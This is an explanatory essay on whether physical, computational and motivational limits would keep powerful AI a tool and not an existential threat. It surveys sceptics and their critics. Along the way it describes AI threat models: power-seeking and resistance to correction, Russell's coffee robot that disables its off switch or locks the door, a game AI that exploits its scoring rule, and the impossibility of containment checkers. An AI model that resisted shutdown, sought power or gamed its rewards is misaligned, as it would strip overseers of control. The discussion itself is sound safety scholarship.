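# Whether the limits of powerful AI would keep it a tool rather than a threat to humanity

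## The claim, and the kinds of limit it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to need a human mind, such as translating a contract, writing a program or proving a theorem. The people who build and study it have long disputed whether it could also endanger humanity as a whole. Alan Turing was already answering objections to thinking machines in the mid-twentieth century. In 2009 a panel of the field's American association was sceptical that people might lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, quotes its verdict in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). By May 2023 opinion had shifted enough for many of the best-known scientists in AI to sign a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk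 and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) records how far apart experts still are, with Yampolskiy at one extreme putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99% and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, at the other putting it at effectively zero.

One set of reasons for a low figure rests on the view that even very capable AI will stay limited in ways that keep it useful and stop it from endangering humanity. On this view, it will remain a tool, meaning a system that does what people direct it to do and takes no lasting initiative of its own. Satellite navigation is a tool because it works out a route and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent, by contrast, is an AI system that chooses and carries out many steps towards a goal, using software or equipment, with little supervision. An agent arranging a conference would find the hotel, pay the deposit and write to the speakers.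 Yampolskiy thinks the line between the two is fuzzy and will move as tools gain abilities.

An existential threat is a danger of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, mainly for extinction, because that is what most of the public argument is about. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three end states: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and a permanent loss of human influence that might leave people alive and even prosperous. A financial crash, however bad, is none of these if people can rebuild afterwards. The definition matters because a limit that stops a machine from killing everyone may do nothing to prevent a slow handover of authority.

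### An argument in four premises

Put as an argument, the claim looks like this:

1. Limits: powerful AI will have certain limits.
2. Blocking: those limits close the routes by which AI could bring about an existential catastrophe.
3. Benefits: the same limits leave intact what people want from AI.
4. Persistence: the limits hold as AI grows more capable.

Therefore powerful AI will be a useful tool and no threat to humanity.

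The conclusion needs all four premises. The limits premise establishes that there are limits for the other three to describe. The blocking premise is needed because a limit can be real and have no bearing on danger. No machine will forecast the weather on a given day next year, but an AI could cause a catastrophe without that forecast. Without the benefits premise, AI might still be harmless, but only because nobody could put it to use. The benefits premise also supports the persistence premise, since companies have good reason to pay engineers to remove a limit that loses them customers. Without the persistence premise, the argument applies only to the systems of one particular year.

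The limits would have to block the best-known route from powerful AI to a threat to humanity, which Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct as follows. People find it hard to state exactly what they want from a machine, as King Midas did when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Whatever goal the machine ends up with, some instrumental goals will serve it, such as acquiring resources or staying switched on, because they help with almost any purpose. AI may then take over the research that produces better AI, and do it better with each round. This recursive self-improvement, an idea that goes back to Irving John Good in 1965, could carry a system far past human intelligence in a short time. When its owners notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it resists because correction would defeat its goal, and by then it can outmaneuver them.

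*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides a similar argument, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, into separate conditions. Some AI systems would have to outperform the best people at work that brings power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They would also have to pursue goals consistently over long periods and detect whether they are in training or in use. Some of them would need goals that match the intended ones in training but diverge afterwards. They would then have to seek power to achieve those goals, and humanity would have to lose its own power permanently. If a limit on AI prevented any one of these conditions, humanity would not lose power in this way.

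Another threat is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to do harm and the AI needs no aims at all. Swoboda and colleagues cite a drug-design system that researchers used to generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a gradual route to catastrophe, in which damage to economic and political structures builds up until a shock causes irreversible collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a route to permanent disempowerment that may involve no disaster. People hand consequential decisions to machines, lose the habit and the means of making them, and eventually have no realistic way to take them back.

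The more routes to harm there are, the harder it is to show that AI's limits would block them all. Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, objects in a passage quoted by Yampolskiy that every doomsday story depends on a long chain of ifs and fails if any one of them does. Suppose a route has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of happening. The chance of completing the route is (1/2)^5, about 3%. With ten such routes, also independent, the chance of completing at least one is 1 − (31/32)^10, about 27%. These numbers are only an illustration. Real routes share weak points, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that using a single multiplication for all cases would hide the differences between mechanisms. Still, finding each story far-fetched is not enough to establish the blocking premise.

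Critics challenge different premises, as Yampolskiy's replies to sceptics illustrate. He accepts that physics limits computation, but replies that such limits offer no protection if they lie above the human level. When he argues that tools will gradually become agents, he is disputing that the limit will last. He questions whether regulation is a limit at all, given how poorly laws against hacking, computer viruses and spam have worked. The benefits premise faces a different objection, which is that if customers prefer systems that act for them, keeping AI a tool means giving up something they value.

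### Five kinds of limit

Sceptics name five kinds of limit. The first would apply to any intelligence, because calculation takes energy and time, and because no amount of intelligence can recover information that nobody has collected. The second is unreliability. A system that gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, and cannot catch its own mistakes, will complete a hundred steps without error only about 37% of the time. The third concerns aims. LeCun holds that evolution gave people the drive to control resources and influence others, and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines. The fourth is a lack of physical means, such as hands, factories and power stations. The fifth comes from institutions, through laws, permissions and the slow pace at which firms adopt anything new.

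Some of these limits are internal to the AI system, as when a language model invents a court case. Others are external, meaning they lie in the world around the system. If a drug needs a five-year trial, it needs one whether a chemist or a computer designed it. Better engineering can directly reduce internal limits and might remove them, but many external limits ease only when people change a law, grant a permission or build a robot. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, base their case for calm mainly on external limits.

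Capability also differs from power. Capability is what a system can do on a task it is given. Power is the ability to change the world, which depends on resources, access and permissions as well as capability. A program that picks winning shares in a simulation has capability, and it would also have power if someone gave it a brokerage account and a billion dollars. Limits of knowledge and reliability restrict capability, while limits of reach and institutions keep capability from turning into power. A lack of aims affects what a system would do with its power, not how much capability or power it has.

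| Kind of limit | Example | Where it lies | What it would block |
|---|---|---|---|
| What any intelligence can know and do | A chaotic system defeats long-range forecasts | In the world | Unbounded self-improvement; outguessing every human move |
| Reliability | A long plan fails on an early mistake | In the system | Carrying out a complex plan without help |
| Aims | A program stops when its task ends | In the system | Power-seeking and resistance to correction |
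| Physical reach | A data centre cannot repair its own power supply | In the world | Turning plans into physical force; surviving without people |
| Institutions | A regulator withholds approval | In the world | Access to money, weapons and essential services |

No single kind of limit in the table rules out every route to harm. A person with bad aims could still misuse an AI that has no aims of its own, so the argument usually combines several kinds of limit.

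### Mueller's version of the argument

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology who has studied information technology for four decades, makes nearly the whole argument in one paper, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). The paper, subtitled "The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance", appeared in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in December. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024) discusses an earlier version and lists the same three fallacies.

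Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that is roughly as able as a person at most mental tasks. Mueller argues against something more powerful, an autonomous and all-powerful machine. This is closer to what others call superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The Neuroscience News article *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat* includes his abstract and a summary from his university. The abstract calls AGI "an unscientific myth" and attributes the myth to three mistakes.

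One belief Mueller disputes is that machine intelligence can become general without limit. He observes that computer scientists disagree about what AGI is. Some define it as matching human intelligence and others as exceeding it, and both definitions depend on an unsettled idea of what human intelligence is. Today's machines do thousands of calculations in an instant, but he thinks this does not make them creative or able to solve complex problems. Physics also limits how large a machine can be and how much it can compute. These points support the premise that AI has limits. The point about physics also supports the premise that the limits will last, because redesigning a machine cannot change the laws of physics.

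The next mistake Mueller identifies is anthropomorphism, by which he means attributing goals, desires and a will to survive to machines that have none. His example is an AI program in a boat-racing video game that collected more points by circling the course than it would have by winning the race. Mueller blames a badly written scoring rule, though some observers see disobedience. He compares the case to regulated industries, where clever people follow the letter of the rules and still do bad things, but adds that engineers can reprogram a machine. His point about motives supplies a limit of aims. It also supports the blocking premise, since a system that wants nothing has no reason to seek power or resist correction.

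The remaining mistake is omnipotence, the assumption that superior calculation brings unlimited physical power. To escape human control, an AI would need robots or something like them to act for it, a source of energy, and infrastructure to maintain itself. A data centre has none of these unless people provide them. Mueller could accept that the machine is highly intelligent and still deny that it has power, so this part of the case bears almost entirely on the blocking premise.

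His support for the premise about benefits comes from his policy advice, not from the three fallacies. He argues that AI is many separate applications, each already subject to some authority. Copyright law covers data scraping, for example, and doctors and the Food and Drug Administration oversee medical uses. In his view, sector-by-sector rules could restrain harmful uses without restricting useful ones, whereas fear of AGI invites sweeping and possibly authoritarian controls over all information technology. The premise that the limits will persist has the least support. Apart from the physics argument, the university's summary describes only AI that does not act autonomously "right now" and that people can correct "in its current form".

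### Who holds the claim and who rejects it

Yampolskiy sorted the arguments of AI-risk sceptics into six groups: priorities, technical, AI safety, ethical, biased and miscellaneous. The claim that limits would keep AI a tool draws mostly on the technical group. Its thirteen entries include "Superintelligence is Impossible", "AI Can be Just a Tool", "We can Always just Turn it Off" and the objection that AI has no body and so cannot hurt anyone. He lists faith in regulation under miscellaneous. Many of the other objections do not concern limits. A person can think AGI too distant to worry about, or climate change more urgent, or even that smarter beings deserve to replace humanity, without believing that anything will hold AI back.

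The classification comes from Yampolskiy, an opponent of such scepticism, who likens doubt about AI risk to climate denial and dismisses most objections in a few lines. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), his later survey with Ambartsoumean, is more careful in one respect, because it separates people who dismiss the dangers altogether from those who accept some danger but doubt its extent. Most versions of the limits claim fall in the second group. Mueller, for example, thinks AI raises real policy problems.

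Besides Mueller and LeCun, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute has called it very unlikely that such systems could get out of control and destroy humanity. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, disagree, as does the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of the current worry.

Field surveyed lesser-known people in AI to see how their opinions divide. He wrote to 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. Their beliefs clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool and as an uncontrollable agent. About 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. But 51% expected drives towards self-preservation and control to emerge in advanced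 systems. Industry staff leaned most towards the tool view, and safety researchers leaned least towards it. The percentages are rough because only about one in ten people replied and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship. The clustering is more interesting because it suggests that people accept or reject several of the limits together.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, then compared optimists with pessimists pair by pair to find exactly where they disagree. On existential risk, about two-thirds of the basic disagreements concerned causes and forecasts, 19% concerned present facts, and 11% concerned values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects capability to grow gradually enough for safety measures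 to keep pace, a form of the persistence premise, and a wide spread of well-behaved AI systems to make failures recoverable, a form of blocking. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and keep improving, and he thinks an existential failure allows no second attempt. Koçak and colleagues reduce the dispute to whether AI is an artefact whose makers can anticipate and control its behaviour (design) or a process whose capabilities and failures exceed human foresight (emergence).

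## The view that physics, computation and uncertainty limit any intelligence

Mueller's appeal to physics was the strongest support for the persistence premise. In a fuller version of the argument, machines may become far more intelligent than people, but the extra intelligence would soon stop helping, because results also depend on measurements, energy, materials and time, which thinking does not supply. A machine a thousand times cleverer than the best human strategist might then do only slightly better, and people could keep up with it.

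### Six limits on any machine

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list such limits in *From AGI to ASI*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies trying to build AGI, so they have no professional reason to play down the technology. They count a system as superintelligent only if it would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. Even such a system, they write, would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

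Some of the limits come from fundamental physics. No signal travels faster than light, so a message between computers on opposite sides of the Earth needs at least a fifteenth of a second to travel along the surface. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Bremermann's limit caps the speed of computation, and the Bekenstein bound caps the amount of information that a finite space with finite energy can hold.

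The time experiments take is another limit. When a simulation is too imprecise to replace an experiment, a researcher who wants to know how a drug affects mice over two years has to wait two years. Manipulating matter also takes time, energy and materials. Building a power station takes all three, even with a perfect blueprint. Some arrangements of matter are impossible to build even though they are easy to describe.

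Every agent also has incomplete knowledge and instruments of finite precision, which limit what it can predict and therefore what it can control. For example, no amount of reasoning can recover the contents of a letter that someone burned before anyone read it.

The last two limits are mathematical. Complexity theory studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. A salesman looking for the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10^16 routes to compare if he checks them all. With 60 cities he has about 7 × 10^79, close to the number of atoms in the observable universe. Logic shows that some problems cannot be solved with any amount of computation. Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop, which is known as the halting problem. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic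 that a computer could apply leaves some true statements without a proof.

Physicists doubt that any machine, however exotic, could escape the logical limits, for reasons Fox (2024) explains in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. As far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics governs every physical process, a quantum computer can simulate any quantum process, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. Better hardware can therefore speed up a calculation, but it cannot compute anything that an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory could not.

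### How small errors grow in a game of pinball

Chaotic systems are the clearest example of how quickly better thinking can stop helping. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives an example in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023). The example simplifies the game to a ball bouncing between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 centimetres. The player wants to keep the ball among the disks for as long as possible.

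Imagine two possible paths for the ball, parallel and a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, the two paths strike it where the surface faces slightly different ways, and the two directions differ by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles the difference, so the paths leave the disk at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. They must then cover at least the distance L before the next collision, by which time they are at least (2L/R) × d apart. With these measurements, 2L/R is 5. Every bounce multiplies the error by five or more:

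error after N bounces ≥ 5^N × starting error

Suppose the player can place the ball to within the width of an atom, about 10^-10 metres. Twelve bounces multiply this error by 5^12, or roughly 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk.

The same formula shows that extra precision adds little foresight. A player who places the ball to within a millimetre loses track of it after two bounces. Atomic precision is ten million times finer, but it lets the player predict only ten more bounces. The player cannot keep refining the aim, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain. A faster computer would not help much, because the geometry is simple enough for a ruler and compass and the error comes from the measurement that goes into the calculation.

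Heninger and Johnson report in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that atmospheric simulations are useless for forecasting weather more than about ten days ahead, beyond which historical averages for the place are a better guide. Shorter-range forecasts have improved roughly linearly over time. They guess that this is because computing power has grown exponentially while the problem has become exponentially harder.

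They say such a task has a low ceiling, meaning that even a superintelligence could not become very good at it. If predicting human behaviour also had a low ceiling, AI could be less dangerous, because manipulation is easier when the manipulator can predict the response. Heninger and Johnson note that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. They think it likely that chaos makes some important aspects of behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a machine to gain precise, long-term control over a person. But they also say that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty or damps it out. Forecasting tournaments can also measure how well machines predict human affairs in practice.

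### Kelly and Chollet on the limits of thinking

Two essays from 2017 gave early versions of this case, both directed against the idea of an intelligence explosion, or runaway recursive self-improvement.

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) objects to ranking intelligence on a single scale, with animals at the bottom, people above them and machines about to overtake people. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator beats everybody at arithmetic. Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He also expects every mind to involve trade-offs, so a machine built to do everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. Since temperature, speed and every other physical quantity seem to be finite, he sees no reason to think intelligence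 is infinite, or even that its maximum is far above the human level.

The part of the essay most relevant to danger is his attack on "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Nobody could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because the necessary data do not exist yet, and the experiments that would produce them run at the speed of a cell's metabolism. He thinks simulation helps less than people hope, because a model runs faster than the thing it represents only by leaving something out, and checking whether the omission matters takes another experiment.

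Kelly's argument that intelligence is not a ladder is good biology, but it offers little reassurance, since a machine could be bad at remembering acorns and still exceed people at hacking, chemistry and persuasion. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also rejects the single scale, and concludes that blunders on obvious tasks do not by themselves show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. Kelly's question of why people could not already be at the maximum is fair, but it is not evidence that they are.

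Kelly also wrote that the inputs to AI were growing exponentially but the outputs were not. This claim has held up only in part. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, has grown about tenfold a year, and they cite findings of accelerating performance on many tests. But they cannot say whether further exponential growth in computing will bring exponential gains in ability, linear ones or something in between. The argument about thinkism does not depend on the answer, because it would apply to any mind, however intelligent.

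François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, published *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* in November 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes and answers it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet mainly argues that intelligence depends on body, environment and culture as well as the brain, so nobody can raise it without limit by improving the brain alone. He says a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence. He also argues that every intelligent system we know of is specialised for its own problem, citing a theorem that no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems.

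MIRI's reply accepts the theorem but denies that it has any bearing on the real world. The theorem averages over possible problems, most of which have no pattern, whereas in our universe the future resembles the past. For a coin of unknown bias that has landed M heads and N tails, a simple rule due to Laplace gives the probability of heads on the next toss as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After a thousand heads in a row, this is 1,001/1,002. A predictor that began by treating every possible sequence of tosses as equally likely would still give 50%. Laplace's rule does worse in some imaginable worlds but better in any world where coins have biases, and a person who can also spot alternating patterns does better still. So some minds are more general than others in the real world, which is why humans rather than octopuses have walked on the Moon.

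Yudkowsky's other example is Go, a board game that people learn from living masters and centuries of recorded matches. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, far surpassed the best humans after three days of playing against itself. This counts against the idea that a mind must draw its skill from a surrounding culture. But Go was a favourable case, because its rules are exact and fit inside the computer, so each practice game took very little time and had a certain result. A machine learning how to treat cancer or run an army can't practise in a perfect simulation, so Kelly's point about experiments still holds there.

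Chollet gives a simpler version of his view of self-improvement in the podcast interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*. He says it is entirely possible to speed up a problem-solving process, but no system exists in isolation, and improving one part of it makes another part the bottleneck. There is a large, separate dispute about whether AI research itself has such bottlenecks.

### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

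*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known discussion of how bottlenecks limit the value of intelligence in a particular job. Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once every plane has a pilot, hiring more pilots adds little. He proposes to treat intelligence the same way, by asking what else a task needs and at what point a shortage of it limits what more intelligence can add.

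He assumes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Five things would still hold it back:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals, hardware and conversations with people all take time, and experiments often have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
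- Some systems are intrinsically complex. Even a very powerful AI could predict the motion of three bodies under mutual gravity only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments, as they do with clinical trials.
- Physical laws are absolute, including the minimum energy for erasing a bit.

The list overlaps heavily with the one in *From AGI to ASI*, but Amodei adds a way to reason about time. If a treatment takes ten years to develop, with two spent thinking and eight spent waiting for cells, animals and patients, a machine that thought instantly would still need eight years, which illustrates the sceptic's case. But if the machine also invented a way to learn from cultured cells what had previously required live animals, it could shorten the wait, and so the whole project, to three years. Amodei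 expects this to happen widely. He thinks other factors will limit intelligence at first, but that over time it will find ways round most of them, though never round the laws of physics.

He therefore rejects both the view that superior intelligence would transform everything in days and the view that the physical world and society would let it add very little. His evidence comes from biology, where he once worked. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that having many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. The same few scientists tend to make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another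 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

Amodei calls all of this guesswork, and he runs a company that sells such AI. The CRISPR example is still hard for a sceptic to dismiss, because neither the laws of physics nor slow experiments explain most of those 25 years. A reader in the *Machines of Loving Grace* discussion thread on the forum LessWrong thinks Amodei concedes too much, and doubts that anyone can be confident there is no way to speed up or get around most of his bottlenecks.

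Amodei also thinks a system can face all five limiting factors and still be dangerous. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay on the dangers of AI, he uses the same definition of powerful AI and says that this is the level of capability that raises "civilizational concerns" for him.

### How far above people the ceiling lies

These limits would prevent a catastrophe only if they took effect before a machine became able to cause one. A human brain obeys every physical law on the list and runs on about 20 watts. A one-gigawatt data centre uses 50 million times as much power. Even if computers never used energy more efficiently than brains, physics would still allow machines to do much more thinking than any person. Partly for this reason, Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts large groups of AI systems working together,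 which can copy themselves and share what they learn.

People have also shown how much an intelligence can do within the limits. In its reply, MIRI imagines showing someone from 1517 the design of an air conditioner. They would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they would not know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. The laws of physics and the limits on computation were the same then as now.

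Chollet has a good answer to this example. Brains did not improve between 1517 and 2017, but civilisation's store of experiments, instruments and written knowledge grew, and that growth took five centuries. The comparison between people and chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky also makes, avoids this objection because their brains differ. Chimpanzees live under the same physical laws as people and have had just as long, yet people decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests. Both comparisons show that the known limits leave room for an enormous difference in power, though not how quickly a cleverer machine would pull ahead.

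The mathematical limits are also less strict in practice than they sound. Complexity results often describe the worst case, and Genewein and colleagues point out that approximate solutions frequently work well and take far less computing. A delivery firm can accept a route slightly longer than the best one, and software can find such a route without checking 7 × 10^79 possibilities. Some of the supposed barriers are also unproven. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, for example, holds that certain logic puzzles take exponentially more time as they get bigger. AI systems have recently produced candidate refutations of it, though it would be rash to rely on them.

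Heninger describes how skilled pinball players deal with chaos. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim carefully and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, so they don't have to predict its path over dozens of bounces. This keeps the ball out of the part of the table where prediction fails. The main objection from readers who replied to Heninger and Johnson was that an intelligent agent would likewise choose plans that do not depend on predicting the unpredictable, and would correct its course as events unfolded. People have long dealt with weather, for example, by building roofs. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also accepts that chaos restricts what a superintelligence could do, but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity and taking over.

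Other readers pointed out that steering works only while the agent stays in contact with the system and keeps intervening. Opponents who react quickly can undo a small push, and they can make themselves harder to predict by basing some decisions on chance. Someone who goes to the countryside without a telephone might escape a machine's influence. Chaos therefore makes it implausible that a machine could set events in motion and have them unfold for years exactly as it predicted, but it is much less of an obstacle to a plot that the machine keeps revising.

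The logical limits also constrain the people who want to keep a machine under control. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue that no one can write a checker that always tells correctly whether running a given program on a given input will harm people. If such a checker existed, someone could take any program and write a second one that runs the first and, once it has finished, does something harmful. The second program would cause harm only if the first one eventually stopped, so applying the checker to the second would reveal whether the first ever stops. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved to be unsolvable.

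The proof covers arbitrary programs, but engineers may still be able to verify a particular program that they have designed to be verifiable. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that programs simple enough to verify would be too restricted to help with problems such as epidemics and poverty. Fox thinks they overstate their result, and argues that it may be possible to decide whether an arbitrary machine is contained or moral. Even if he is right, the halting problem does not protect people, because a machine can do harm without solving it. People might have to solve it, however, to guarantee that every possible machine is safe.

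Genewein and colleagues say in *From AGI to ASI* that it is hard to infer from the fundamental limits they list which concrete abilities are out of reach, which weakens any argument from those limits to safety. They cannot tell from the limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate and wildlife of pre-industrial times. The same goes for dangerous abilities. Whether a machine could design a virus that spreads unnoticed depends on facts about viruses and laboratories, and neither the speed of light nor Gödel's theorem settles it. Fox recalls how often experts have wrongly said that no machine would ever do a certain thing, such as beat a top professional at Go. He is confident of only two such predictions, that no machine will break the laws of physics and that none will compute what is uncomputable. None of the routes to catastrophe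 that Carlsmith, Swoboda and Sienicki describe requires a machine to do either.

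## The view that AI has no aims of its own

Even if a machine could defeat humanity within the laws of physics, it would need a reason to try. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has long argued that intelligence does not provide one. In a contribution to Edge's *WHAT DO YOU THINK ABOUT MACHINES THAT THINK?* (2015), he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal must come from elsewhere. A chess program would be just as good at losing if its programmer reversed the scoring. Pinker attributes despots and serial killers to natural selection, which shaped human hormones and brain circuits, rather than to intelligence. He finds it telling that so few people who make predictions about AI imagine it developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

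LeCun makes a similar argument as an engineer. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador say that people associate intelligence with dominance because humans evolved in groups where status helped them survive. LeCun often mentions orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary and show little interest in ruling one another. Machines did not evolve in groups as humans did, so he expects them to pursue whatever objectives their builders give them. He wants builders to write those objectives explicitly and to add guardrails that the machine must respect in every plan. For example, a kitchen robot could have a built-in rule against waving a knife near people.

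Pinker restated his position in September 2026, after the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he accepted that the dangers of AI are real but warned that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that he declined the debate and again argued that the doomsday scenarios rest on confusing intelligence with the urge to dominate. His example was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips. He also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. In November he returned to the difference between AI safety and AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

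According to IT之家, Pinker does take seriously the dangers of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without adequate constraints. He recommends careful safety engineering, with independent oversight and human control. His worry about agents makes his position more modest than it first sounds. He thinks AI will be safe if people constrain it properly, which is different from thinking that it has no aims of its own.

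### How fetching coffee could lead to resistance

Pinker's opponents agree with him that intelligence and goals are separate. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal. These opponents expect a machine to seek power because it helps with something else, as a charity seeks money, rather than for its own sake.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrates this with a robot that has to fetch coffee. Suppose the robot has an off switch, there is a 10% chance that someone will press it before the coffee arrives, and nothing else can go wrong. The robot succeeds 90% of the time if it leaves the switch alone, and always succeeds if it disables the switch first. A robot that ranks plans only by the chance of delivering coffee will therefore disable the switch. It has no fear of death and no wish to rule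 anyone. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, which the robot pursues only because it can't fetch the coffee when it is switched off.

LeCun answered Russell in a public Facebook exchange in 2019. He said the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards. In the example, an engineer could subtract half a point for tampering with the switch. The robot would then leave the switch alone, because that would score 0.9 and disabling it would score only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

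This penalty covers only the trick the engineer thought of. A robot that loses points for touching the switch could lock the kitchen door so that nobody else can touch it either. LeCun expects engineers to add rules as they discover such gaps, much as societies add laws. That works if the machine lets them, but a new rule might make the robot less likely to get the coffee, so the reasoning that led it to protect its switch could also lead it to protect its current objective.

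For this to happen, the robot must have a goal that persists from one step to the next. It must be able to plan well enough to consider indirect actions, such as locking a door. It must also know that the switch exists, what it does and how to reach it. A thermostat maintains a set temperature all winter but will never defend itself, because it has no information about being unplugged. The length of the job also matters, because a short job is less likely to be interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is one in a million, disabling the switch gains the robot almost nothing, and even a little time or effort spent doing so would outweigh the gain. The argument is therefore much stronger for a machine that runs a company for ten years than for one that translates a letter.

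### Karnofsky's proposal for a machine that only gives advice

Holden Karnofsky proposed avoiding the problem by building the machine without the part that acts. In 2012 he was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and people kept asking him to evaluate the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. The institute wanted to work out how to give a superintelligent agent the right values before anyone switched it on. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) put the chance of a disastrous outcome from this approach above 90%, even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the proof that the values were right. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one allowed no experiments.

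Karnofsky proposed building AGI as a tool rather than an agent. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on distance and traffic and displays the best one. It has no reason to trick the driver into accepting that route. A tool and an agent would both first calculate which action would best serve a stated objective. The tool would then explain the action and its likely consequences to a person, while the agent would carry it out. Programmers can separate the calculation from the action in nearly all existing software, and Karnofsky saw no reason why AGI should be different. He distinguished his tool, which would have no wishes, from an imprisoned superintelligence that answers questions while wishing it could escape.

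Karnofsky had already heard several objections. Some people told him that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that such a program would inevitably be an agent. He replied that the self-improvement process could stop after a fixed number of rounds and produce a better tool. Another objection was that a tool would have to act to gather data. He said it could treat its data as fixed and recommend what people should collect next. Others said that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. Karnofsky thought that a programmer greedy enough to do that would also ignore any theory of safe values, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

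Yudkowsky replied later that year that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, not a design. Google Maps can score routes because it has a map with a known travel time for every road, but nobody has such a map for curing cancer. He compared the problem to the Rubik's Cube, where researchers spent about 30 years on the mathematics and programming needed to solve any position in 20 moves or fewer. A machine that outdid them would have to do original computer science and write its own new programs, which is far more than scoring a list of options.

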